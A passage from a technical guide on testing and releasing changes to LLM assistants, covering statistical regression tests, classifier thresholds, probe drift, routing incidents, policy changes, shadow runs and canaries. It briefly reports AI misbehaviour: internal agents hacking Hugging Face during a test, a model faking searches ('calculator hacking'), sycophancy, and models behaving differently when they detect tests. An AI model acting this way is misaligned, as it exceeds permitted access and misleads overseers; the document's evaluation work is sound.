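McNemar's test found no significant difference, but that alone is not enough for the manager to pass v42, because a suite that is too small can miss a real loss. Suppose v41 passes 45 of 50 cases and v42 passes 40, with five negative flips and no positive ones. The pass rate has fallen by 10 percentage points. But if flips in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. If the retailer approved every change that showed no significant loss, the teams with the fewest test cases would find approval easiest.

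In a non-inferiority test, the new version passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin. The team sets the margin before running the suite, as the largest loss it would accept in return for the benefit of the change. Suppose the head of product safety would accept a loss of 2 points on ordinary questions in exchange for shorter and cheaper answers. The measured loss is 1 point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.6. Because the interval includes losses larger than 2 points, v42 does not pass.

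The engineers can't conclude that v42 is worse either, because the interval also includes zero loss. Bhardwaj gives tests a third verdict, inconclusive, for results like this, and the remedy is to test more cases. If v42 were as good as v41 and 9% of cases flipped, the engineers would need about 1,770 cases for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, or about 785 with a 3-point margin.

The retailer has to set the margin by judging how much harm a drop in performance could do. A margin that suits delivery questions would be too wide for safety warnings, where the retailer may want no loss at all. Losses within the margin can also add up. If ten successive releases each lose 1 point and each pass against the one before, the assistant ends up 10 points worse without failing a test. The retailer can catch this by also comparing each release with a fixed older one, such as the best release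 of the past year.

### Looking inside the average

The 25 negative flips could be spread evenly across the suite or concentrated in one part of it. Suppose that 30 of the core cases concern faulty goods. Release 118 passes 28 of them and release 119 passes 20, with eight negative flips and no positive ones. On the other 470 cases, release 119 does slightly better, with 425 passes against 422. The new line would then be a small improvement for most customers and a large loss for those with faulty goods, which the 1-point fall in the overall pass rate would not reveal.

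A slice is a group of cases that share a feature, such as a faulty product. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) made the early case for testing by slices. The researchers used five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, with four prompts, to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and treated every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. Overall, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong, so the researchers considered it hopeless to require every case to pass.

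In a set of 174 discussions from the software site GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of the regressions, so a typical regression was an abusive discussion that the newer model labelled harmless. Such errors are especially hard to see in overall accuracy when the important cases are rare. In the other dataset, only 41 of 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that labelled everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt.

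The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. After one update, accuracy on the larger dataset fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. Both models were snapshots behind the same alias, gpt-3.5-turbo. The models are long out of date and the task was narrow, so the percentages apply only to that setting, but the reasons for checking the individual results behind an average still hold.

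Slices are small, so only large losses stand out. Testing many slices also raises the risk of false alarms. An engineer who tests 20 at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one, even if nothing has changed. Naming the important slices before running the suite helps. The impact review had already picked out dangerous products, so the retailer can take its result of eight flips in one direction and none in the other at face value, because a split that one-sided has less than a 1% chance of occurring by luck. If an engineer notices a bad slice only after the run, she can write new cases for it and test again.

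Some slices are hard to name in advance. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) finds them automatically for AI agents that repair software. It runs the old version on the test set and records how the agent worked, such as how it moved between exploring the code, editing it and testing the result. A search program then groups related cases on which the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change, engineers run the new version on a few cases from each group. A model trained on the old recordings estimates which groups are now more likely to fail, and the engineers test those first.

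The resulting groups were more consistent than those from two standard clustering methods, and checking slices in the ranked order uncovered damaged ones sooner than checking them in random order. But random order is a weak baseline. A stronger one would have been an experienced engineer's guesses about which slices were damaged, based on the description of the change.

If the faulty-goods slice did look this bad, the retailer could still keep short answers. The prompt engineer could add an instruction that the assistant must always state exceptions and safety warnings. This would be a new prompt, v43, and it would need its own run of the suite.

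### Turning results into a decision

A team can use software to turn test scores into a release decision. Maiorano's gate checks each build of a marketing assistant against five targets. The assistant must complete at least 80% of its tasks, keep track of the context in 90% of multi-step research tests, pass 95% of safety tests, and give a source in 80% of the answers that need one. It must also respond within 15 seconds in 95% of cases. The gate promotes a build that meets every target. If any score falls below 70% of its target, the decision is to roll back. All other builds are put on hold for a person to decide.

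Over four weeks, the gate ran 38 times, resulting in 36 promotions, two rollbacks and no holds. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed a source had one. An analysis of the same data found that the gate would have promoted both builds without the check for sources. These results are limited evidence for the whole design, because both rejected builds had the same fault, no run triggered the hold rule, and the assistant had no outside customers yet.

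The gate compares each build with fixed targets, not with the previous build. In two consecutive runs on suites of 106 tests, task success fell from 97.2% to 91.5%, and the gate promoted the second build because it was still above the 80% target. The fall may have been noise, but a build could score 15 points below the first one and still meet that target. The rollback threshold for safety is 66.5%, so the gate would hold a build that failed three in ten safety tests rather than roll it back. The retailer would also want a minimum score for each important slice and a comparison with release 118.

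A gate is software, so its rules need tests too. Maiorano's published pseudocode treats a low number as bad for every measure, so if implemented literally, it would reject a build for answering too quickly. The real gate evidently worked differently, since it promoted the fastest build in the series.

### Finding the line responsible

When a new prompt fails the suite, engineers can use ablation to find which part caused the failure. xAI's engineers used this method to find the harmful lines in Grok's instructions. For a 40-line prompt, an engineer makes 40 versions, each with a different line removed, and compares each version's test results with those of the full prompt. If the warnings return when line 17 is removed, that line is the likely cause.

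Commey used a related design, adding pieces of general advice that many people would expect to help to a plain prompt and measuring the effect of each. He tested two small models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following detailed instructions.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt |
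|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction, Llama 3 | 0/30 | 2/30 | 28/30 |
| Data extraction, Qwen 2.5 | 4/30 | 22/30 | 30/30 |
| Answers with citations, Llama 3 | 19/30 | 22/30 | 16/30 |
| Answers with citations, Qwen 2.5 | 26/30 | 9/30 | 16/30 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's score on extraction from 4 to 22 but lowered its score on cited answers from 26 to 9. Llama's score on cited answers rose slightly under the same rules. An engineer who had tested only extraction, or only Llama, would have missed Qwen's drop and approved the rules.

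Thirty cases is a small sample, and each model answered each case only once, but chance can't easily explain a fall from 26 passes to 9. Even if all four cases that the plain prompt failed had become passes, there would have been 21 negative flips and four positive ones. Coin tosses would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 tries. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be noise. The checks for cited answers looked only for citation marks and expected words, so they did not establish that the cited documents supported the answers.

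Commey tried another prompt that gave the model general guidance to respect each task's format and sources. Qwen still fell from 26 to 21 on cited answers. That difference is too small to prove harm, but it gives no reason to think careful wording makes testing unnecessary.

If two lines both tell the model to include warnings, ablating either one alone changes nothing, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that both are useless. Removing lines in pairs would reveal the overlap, but testing every pair among 40 lines would take 780 more versions. If each of the 40 single-line comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an average of two lines will look harmful even when none is, so it is worth retesting any suspect line on fresh cases.

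People can avoid much of this work by proposing one edit at a time. Release 119 changes a single line, so v41 is already the version without that line. Ablation works just as well before release, but xAI ran its ablations after the harm was done, and Anthropic found a 3% drop through ablation only after a prompt change had gone live.

### What a suite misses

A test suite can only find changes in behaviour that somebody thought to test. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, its release checks included no test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Conventional software has measures of coverage, such as the share of program lines that the tests execute, but *Test Before You Deploy* points out that nothing equally well founded exists for prompts. Bhardwaj proposes measuring which tools and decision paths an agent's tests have used. This could reveal that no test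 issues a refund. It would be less useful for a missing warning, because an answer may take the same path with or without the warning.

Graders make mistakes, and even random ones can hide a small difference between versions. Suppose a grader mislabels 5% of answers at random. If v41 and v42 were equally good on every case, the grader's errors alone would produce about 48 apparent flips in a suite of 500, more than the 45 in the worked example. Errors that favour one version are worse. A grader biased towards long answers would mark v42 down for giving the shorter answers the manager asked for, and one biased towards short answers might overlook the missing warning.

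Maiorano compared his gate's results with human judgements on 60 answers, of which the gate had failed 20 and passed 40. Two people judged the answers without knowing the gate's results, and agreed with them 67% and 63% of the time. Much of that agreement would occur by chance. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement with the gate was 0.17 and 0.00. They agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.36.

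Some of the disagreement arose because the gate had failed 16 of the 20 answers for slowness, which nobody can see in the text. But the gate also made errors in the other direction. A second language model, acting as a judge, rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults that included invented product features and replies that broke off in the middle. The retailer should therefore have people check a sample of both passes and failures from each release.

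Test cases also lose their value when they leak. If the suite uses public questions, a new model's training data may include the answers. A leak can also happen inside the company, when a prompt engineer keeps rewriting a line until the suite passes. The final prompt may then work better on those 500 questions than on customers' questions. Maiorano argues that his team avoided this, citing a success rate that fell as the test bank grew, but harder questions would lower the score whether or not the team had tuned its prompts to the old ones. It is safer to hold back some cases that the prompt's authors never see and to replace them regularly with cases from live conversations.

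Long conversations are harder to cover. Most of the retailer's test cases are single questions, but a customer in a dispute may send 30 messages. A fault that appears in 1% of replies would occur at least once in about a quarter of conversations with 30 replies. Some faults also build up during a conversation. Under v42, the model reads its earlier short replies before writing the next one, which may make later replies even shorter.

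Tests of long conversations have to be hard enough that a bad build can fail them. In Maiorano's study, the score for keeping context was 100% in all 38 runs, so it couldn't distinguish good builds from bad ones. The retailer could replay long conversations from its logs, with customers' details removed, and compare the two releases' replies to the last message. Both releases would then receive the same earlier messages, including replies that v41 wrote. To test how v42 handles a conversation containing its own earlier replies, the engineers need a person or another model to play the customer from the first message. The two releases' conversations soon diverge, however, so their replies can no longer be matched one to one.

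## Changes to safety classifiers, routing and content policies

Classifiers, routes and content policies determine whether a request reaches a model, which model it reaches, and what counts as a good answer, and changes to them need checks that a regression suite doesn't provide. A safety classifier lets nearly every request through, so a suite of 500 questions reveals little about it. If the retailer's input classifier began catching 90% of the suite's 70 must-refuse requests instead of 95%, the suite would show three or four more misses, which could be mistaken for noise.

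### Moving a classifier's threshold

Most classifiers give each request a score and block it if the score reaches a set threshold. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a classifier blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Raising the threshold tends to lower both, because the classifier then blocks fewer requests of either kind.

Consider a much larger hypothetical chatbot that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its engineers propose a higher threshold.

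| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful requests missed per day | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 8.7% | 15.3% |

The change would let through 50 more harmful requests a day and wrongly block about 5,000 fewer harmless ones. Overall accuracy would rise from 99.90% to 99.95%, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would approve the change without noticing that it would double the number of harmful requests let through.

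A higher threshold affects only the requests that score between the old value and the new one, here about 5,050 a day. Reviewers can read a sample of them before release and quickly learn which harmless requests would no longer be flagged. They will learn much less about the harm, because 200 of these requests picked at random would include only about two harmful ones. The engineers need a separate set of known harmful requests to measure the harm. They also need a lot of harmless requests, because the old threshold would flag only about ten in a test set of 10,000, and the new one about five.

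Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm. The new threshold stops blocking 100 harmless requests for each extra harmful one it lets through. Many people would accept that if the harmful requests were mostly insults, but few would if they were requests for help with stalking someone. Engineers can calculate this ratio, but engineering expertise isn't enough to decide whether to accept it.

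*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposed framework for judging deployed language-model systems, argues that the operator should not set such parameters alone, because looser limits make more of its deployments look acceptable. It proposes involving regulators, independent overseers or the communities that bear the risk, depending on the field. At a minimum, it says, operators should publish and justify the parameters. It also separates harms with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, from severe harms, for which it sets a cap instead. If all 1,000 harmful requests were severe and the cap were 60 misses a day, the new threshold would be unacceptable however many harmless requests it spared.

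An outside body can't approve every change to a classifier's threshold, and publishing the exact threshold might help attackers stay just below it. As a workable compromise, outsiders can help set the caps and engineers can move the threshold within them, with approval from someone in the company responsible for preventing the harm. Complaints are a poor guide to the right setting because thousands of people whose requests were blocked can complain the same day, while someone harmed through a request the classifier missed may never learn that the chatbot was involved.

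### Why a model update can break an unchanged classifier

Some classifiers take the text of a request as input. Others, often called probes, use the numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes the text. A simple probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed these numbers. But a new version of the model may compute different numbers for the same sentence, and the probe's weights and threshold were fitted to the old ones.

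Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They used two small Qwen models to convert 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings (lists of about 1,000 numbers). They trained a classifier on the embeddings, froze it, and then added noise to the embeddings to imitate model updates. They measured the classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

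At a noise level of 0.02, the AUC fell from 85% to 50%. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its wrong decisions. An operator who monitored only average confidence could therefore fail to notice that the classifier had become no better than chance. The researchers conclude that operators should retrain such classifiers at every model update.

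However, the simulated drift was much larger than the paper suggests. It describes noise of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but its formula applies the noise separately to each of 896 dimensions. That shifts an embedding of length 1 by about 0.6 (0.02 × √896), which turns it by about 31 degrees. The paper also reports a collapse when every embedding moved the same small distance in the same direction. This is odd, because such a move should change all the scores by about the same amount and leave their ranking almost intact. The paper cautions that real updates may cause a different kind of drift. Its experiment shows that a classifier's confidence is a poor warning of failure, but it does not measure how often updates break classifiers.

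Tests on real changes give more moderate results. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four tasks and applied 12 kinds of change to two open-weight models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, reduced the AUC by 5 points or more in only 0.8–3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, did so in 43–54%. Probes for personal information had a drop that large in 57% of cases, but those for refusals in only 8%. An operator with limited time should therefore prioritise rechecking its probes after fine-tuning.

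A probe that still ranks requests correctly after a model update can fail because its threshold is no longer right. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then tested the frozen probes on 16 public model updates, two of them with a second dataset. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18 probes.

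Many of these updates turned a raw model into a chat model, which a chatbot operator would rarely do to a live product. Four were new versions of an existing chat model, and they are closer to what an operator faces:

| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 (8B Instruct) | 2.3 times | 77.3% | 83.9% |
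| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 (7B Instruct) | 1.0 times | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 times | 73.2% | 74.1% |

After the Mistral update, the probe missed more than twice as many harmful prompts and almost never flagged a harmless one, so users would have had little reason to complain. Four small, older models are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that it is hard to guess whether an update will make a probe miss more harmful prompts or flag more harmless ones.

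The repair is fairly simple. The operator keeps a set of known harmless prompts, runs them through the updated model and moves the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report this result, the false-positive rate returned to 0.96–1.02 times its target. The operator can also use the same prompts to detect damaged probes. In a wider test across many model layers, estimating the false-positive rate from stored prompts detected 92% of the damaged probes, while a check based on AUC detected 2%. Measuring recall still requires labelled harmful prompts.

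This distinction also helps to explain an apparently conflicting result. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) argues that a measured change in a model's internal numbers doesn't by itself mean that a probe has stopped working. But he judges the probes by AUC, which measures ranking. Shire and Kim note that on some of the newer models, the transferred probes, at their default threshold, flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The threshold therefore still needed checking, even though the ranking was preserved.

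These results do not carry over directly to classifiers that read text. A customer's question about a kettle is the same text whichever model answers it, so a separate text classifier on the input gives it the same score after a model change. Duan notes that such classifiers are easier to reuse across models. A text classifier on the output is more likely to be affected, because a new model or prompt changes the answers it reads, as v42 would. Probes matter mostly to companies that run their own models, since customers of a hosted model rarely see its internal numbers.

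### Releasing a new classifier without replacing the old one

Cisco runs classifiers for other companies, so one bad update could block legitimate requests at many customers at once. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco's release platform runs old and new versions side by side, normally with one in production and one in shadow. Engineers never edit a deployed version, and a central program sends each customer's requests to the right version.

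A new machine-learned classifier takes days or weeks to reach customers. Engineers first run it on a large set of stored prompts, and the threat-intelligence team and the model's owners review the cases where its decisions differ from the old version's. The engineers fix systematic errors and then start a shadow run, in which the new version runs in production but its decisions don't affect customers. If the results are good, they move customers over gradually. To reverse the change, they route requests back to the old version, which is still in place, unchanged.

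When an engineer proposes a new signature, a hand-written rule that matches a known attack pattern, the system scans every stored prompt with it and reports which prompts the signature would flag that the old rules did not, and vice versa. The next stage scans the prompts with the full set of classifiers. This takes little compute because the machine-learned parts haven't changed, so the platform can reuse their stored scores.

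Cisco bases its release decisions on changes in recall, the false-positive rate and the flag rate, which is the share of all requests that the classifier flags. Calculating the flag rate requires no labelled data, but the result can be misleading. In the hypothetical chatbot, the flag rate would fall from 0.11% to 0.06%, almost entirely because the classifier would flag fewer harmless requests, and the 50 extra misses would barely affect it.

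Labels also have to be unusually accurate. Swanda and colleagues point out that a labelling error rate higher than the desired false-positive rate would make the tests unworkable. Suppose that 1% of the prompts in a "harmless" test set are really attacks. A perfect classifier would flag all of them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the old threshold's rate in the table. Engineers might then loosen a classifier that was working well.

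Cisco's engineers say that production use has validated the platform, but they don't report how many bad updates it stopped, so their paper is better evidence that the design is practical than that it prevents harm. An operator who copies the platform for probes should also tie each probe to the model version it was fitted to, because rolling back only the model could otherwise leave a probe running on a version it wasn't fitted to.

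### Requests that go to the wrong place

The retailer's router chooses a model by the length of the question, so the small, cheap model would answer "My kettle leaks, can I still use it?", one of the most dangerous questions the shop receives. Abbas and colleagues argue that routing should depend on how bad a wrong answer would be, as well as how likely. Moving the length cut-off affects only questions whose length falls between the old and new values, and the retailer can run those through both models before release. This assumes that the router follows its rule, which was not the case in two incidents in August 2025.

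Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that overlapped in August and made some of its Claude models' answers worse. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and tokens are words or pieces of words. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, and it unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

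The routing was also "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than average, while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September.

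On 25 August, Anthropic introduced another fault by deploying a wrong configuration to some of its servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled the change back. They then added a test for unexpected characters to the deployment process.

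The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code that selects tokens, fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The error depended on factors such as how many requests a server was processing together, and it could disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back there on 4 September. After user reports, it rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back too as a precaution. It also switched to an exact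 method, accepting a small loss of speed.

Anthropic had tests for this kind of problem, including benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. It says the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on production systems.

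A simpler check might have caught the routing fault without anyone reading a conversation. Each server has access to its own configuration and the length of each request it receives, so the system could count the short requests that reach long-context servers. A rise from 0.8% to 16% would be hard to miss. This check would not have caught the other two faults, because those requests went to the right servers and the errors occurred there.

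The other incident happened at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models, and a router chose between faster ones and slower ones that reason at length. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many users had assumed it was a single model. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "autoswitcher" had broken and been out of service for "a chunk of the day", so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Users had therefore been judging GPT-5 partly by a fault in the router.

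In the same post, which Willison reproduced, Altman said that OpenAI was also changing the router's decision boundary and would make it clearer which model was answering. Changing the boundary so soon after the repair made it harder to tell whether the repair or the new boundary had improved the answers. Labelling each answer with its model is a sound remedy, because users and staff can then tell a bad model from a bad routing decision. Altman's post is much less detailed than Anthropic's account and doesn't give the share of requests affected or the cause. The backlash also had other causes, such as the removal of older models that people liked.

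### When the policy changes, so do the right answers

Suppose the retailer's content policy v5 lets the assistant explain how to change the fuse in a plug, and v6 requires it to send all questions about electrical repairs to the service desk. Forty of the 500 cases in the regression suite involve such repairs. If the engineers keep the old labels, a new release that follows v6 perfectly will fail all 40, and the pass rate will appear to fall by 8 points, so the old release will look better because it breaks the new rule.

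The 40 cases therefore need new labels before anyone compares the releases. Even then, a single pass rate would mix two questions. The 40 relabelled cases test whether the new release follows the new rule, and the old release's failures there are expected. The other 460 test whether anything has broken by accident, which the engineers can check with the usual paired comparison.

People will disagree about some cases. For example, "The plug on my kettle feels loose, is that normal?" might be a repair question or a safety question. If two experts who know the policy often label such cases differently, the rule is probably unclear, and the retailer should rewrite it before a prompt engineer tries to implement it.

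*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process. Subject experts label a "golden set" of examples, and each label is tied to a fixed version of the policy. When a policy changes, the experts relabel the set, and staff compare the old and new labels before changing enforcement. Pinterest also measures how often the people and models that apply a policy agree with one another. Low agreement points to an ambiguous policy or poor training. High agreement with many wrong answers suggests that everyone has misunderstood the policy in the same way, so adding more votes wouldn't help.

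A policy change can alter many labels. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a content-moderation dataset of 50,000 notes, 10,000 of which changed label when the policy changed. The dataset was designed to study such changes, so 20% isn't an estimate for a typical revision. The paper's moderation system finds similar past cases in a library and takes a vote among their labels, so staff can apply a new policy by editing the library, without retraining a model or rewriting a prompt. That makes policy changes quicker, but the library then affects behaviour as much as a prompt does, so its version belongs in the release record.

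Relabelling the tests doesn't make a classifier follow the new rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image classifiers that receive the policy along with the image, using images whose correct decision depends on the policy. Existing models often recognised risky content but didn't reliably follow the changed policy. The retailer can check for this by giving its classifier the same fuse question under v5 and v6. If the decision is the same both times, the classifier is probably relying on its training instead of the rule.

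AI developers also publish policies for their models' general behaviour. OpenAI calls its policy the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI puts the date in the web address of a Model Spec edition, such as the 18 December 2025 edition that Sahoo and colleagues cite, while Anthropic's website links to "Claude's Constitution" at an undated address. A dated address works like a snapshot, since later readers can tell which edition a writer meant. An undated address works like an alias, so anyone who relies on the text should save a copy and note the date. When a revision calls for new tests or disclosure, it also matters which model versions follow the text, and neither kind of address shows this.

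### Counting changed outcomes

A change to a classifier, route or policy often alters what kind of response a customer gets. The assistant might refuse a question it used to answer, or pass it to a person. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for this:

```
D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]
```

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version of the system produces, such as answering, declining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests for which the type changes. Engineers estimate it on the regression suite. If the move to policy v6 turns 40 answers into referrals and changes nothing else, D is 40 out of 500 cases, or 8%. If D is 9.2%, six other cases have changed, and somebody should read them.

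Like a count of flips, D can reveal changes that don't show up in totals. If a new release refuses 20 questions that the old one answered, and answers 20 that the old one refused, the refusal rate stays the same, but D is 8%. Some of that 8% may be the usual variation between runs.

D does not measure harm, and Abbas and colleagues stress that a change in outcome may be an improvement. The higher threshold in the hypothetical chatbot would change the outcome of only 0.05% of requests, but those include the 50 extra harmful ones it would let through each day. D also doesn't count changes in the content of an answer when the outcome type stays the same. If v42 drops the warning from its reply about the leaking kettle, the case adds nothing to D because both versions answered the question. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness alongside D.

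## Staged rollout and rollback

A change that passes every test can still fail on live traffic, because customers ask things the tests don't cover. Releasing it in stages limits how many people are exposed to a fault before the operator finds it. Suppose v43, the prompt with the added line about exceptions and safety warnings, has passed the regression suite and will go out as release 120.

| Stage | Who sees the new answers | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
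|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Odd tone, broken features, errors that experts recognise | Questions that staff wouldn't ask |
| Shadow run | Only the engineers | How answers to real questions differ from the old ones | How customers react |
| Canary release | A small share of customers | Reactions, complaints, effects on other systems | Rare harms |
| Wider shares | Perhaps 10%, then 50% | Rarer faults, trouble under heavy load | Faults that take time to develop |
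| Soak period | The same customers, for a fixed time | Slow faults and late complaints | Very rare or seasonal faults |

### Before customers see the change

Employees can describe problems that no test measures, but the retailer's staff know the returns policy, so they rarely ask the muddled questions that customers do. Internal use also carries risks when the system can take actions. In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. Many of the publicly known incidents of this kind involved models that OpenAI never planned to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Internal use of a system that can act therefore needs its own approval and limits. Before OpenAI widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it tested the model's behaviour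 and built a central system that can monitor and stop the model's tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

In a shadow run, the system sends a copy of each live request to v43 and stores the answer, while the customer sees only v41's. Both versions answer the same questions, so the engineers can count flips as they did with the regression suite. They have to disconnect v43 from any tool that can take real actions, or a customer might receive two refunds. Like a replay of old logs, a shadow run can't follow v43 through a whole conversation.

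OpenAI has tested a method similar to the shadow run that uses stored conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers used the counts to forecast how often each kind would occur after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

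When the actual rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, though it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

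The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. A shadow version should therefore run on the same servers and settings as real traffic wherever that is safe.

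Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A detector classified at least 98.9% of records from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Replays can still miss very rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. The researchers all work at OpenAI and graded the replies with an OpenAI model, so independent replication would be valuable. OpenAI has continued with the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by replaying its employees' work with Codex, its programming tool.

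*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests an assistant that handles card problems by having a language model play the customer. Engineers set a pass criterion, then run the current and proposed versions against simulated customers, with made-up responses replacing those from the bank's real systems. A version that meets the criterion becomes eligible for a live A/B test, in which different customers use one of two versions at the same time. One candidate made unnecessary transfers to human staff in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the starting version. In the live test, the share of cases that customers completed without human help was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the bank's previous assistant.

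That gain can't all be credited to simulation, because the new assistant also handled a wider range of requests. The simulated customers were also unrealistically talkative, writing 50 words or fewer in only 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. Because the tests never reached the bank's real systems, they couldn't detect slow responses or unwanted effects on customers' accounts.

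### A canary release in numbers

Take a chatbot with 1 million requests a day. Its engineers give a new version 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 requests a day, and leave the rest on the old version. On the first day, 1.0% of the old version's answers are bad and 1.2% of the new version's are. The z-score compares this difference with its standard error, the typical size of chance variation:

```
z = (0.012 − 0.010) ÷ √(0.012 × 0.988 / 10,000  +  0.010 × 0.990 / 990,000)
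  ≈ 1.8
```

This falls short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the rates stay the same for a second day, the canary will have handled 20,000 requests and z will rise to about 2.6, because doubling the data multiplies z by √2. Even if the new version's true rate is 1.2%, z will exceed 1.96 only about 45% of the time after one day and 73% after two.

By then the canary has produced about 40 extra bad answers, compared with the 4,000 a full release would have produced. The calculation assumes that engineers grade every answer from both versions. If they grade only 10,000 a day from each, z is about 1.4 after one day and 1.9 after two.

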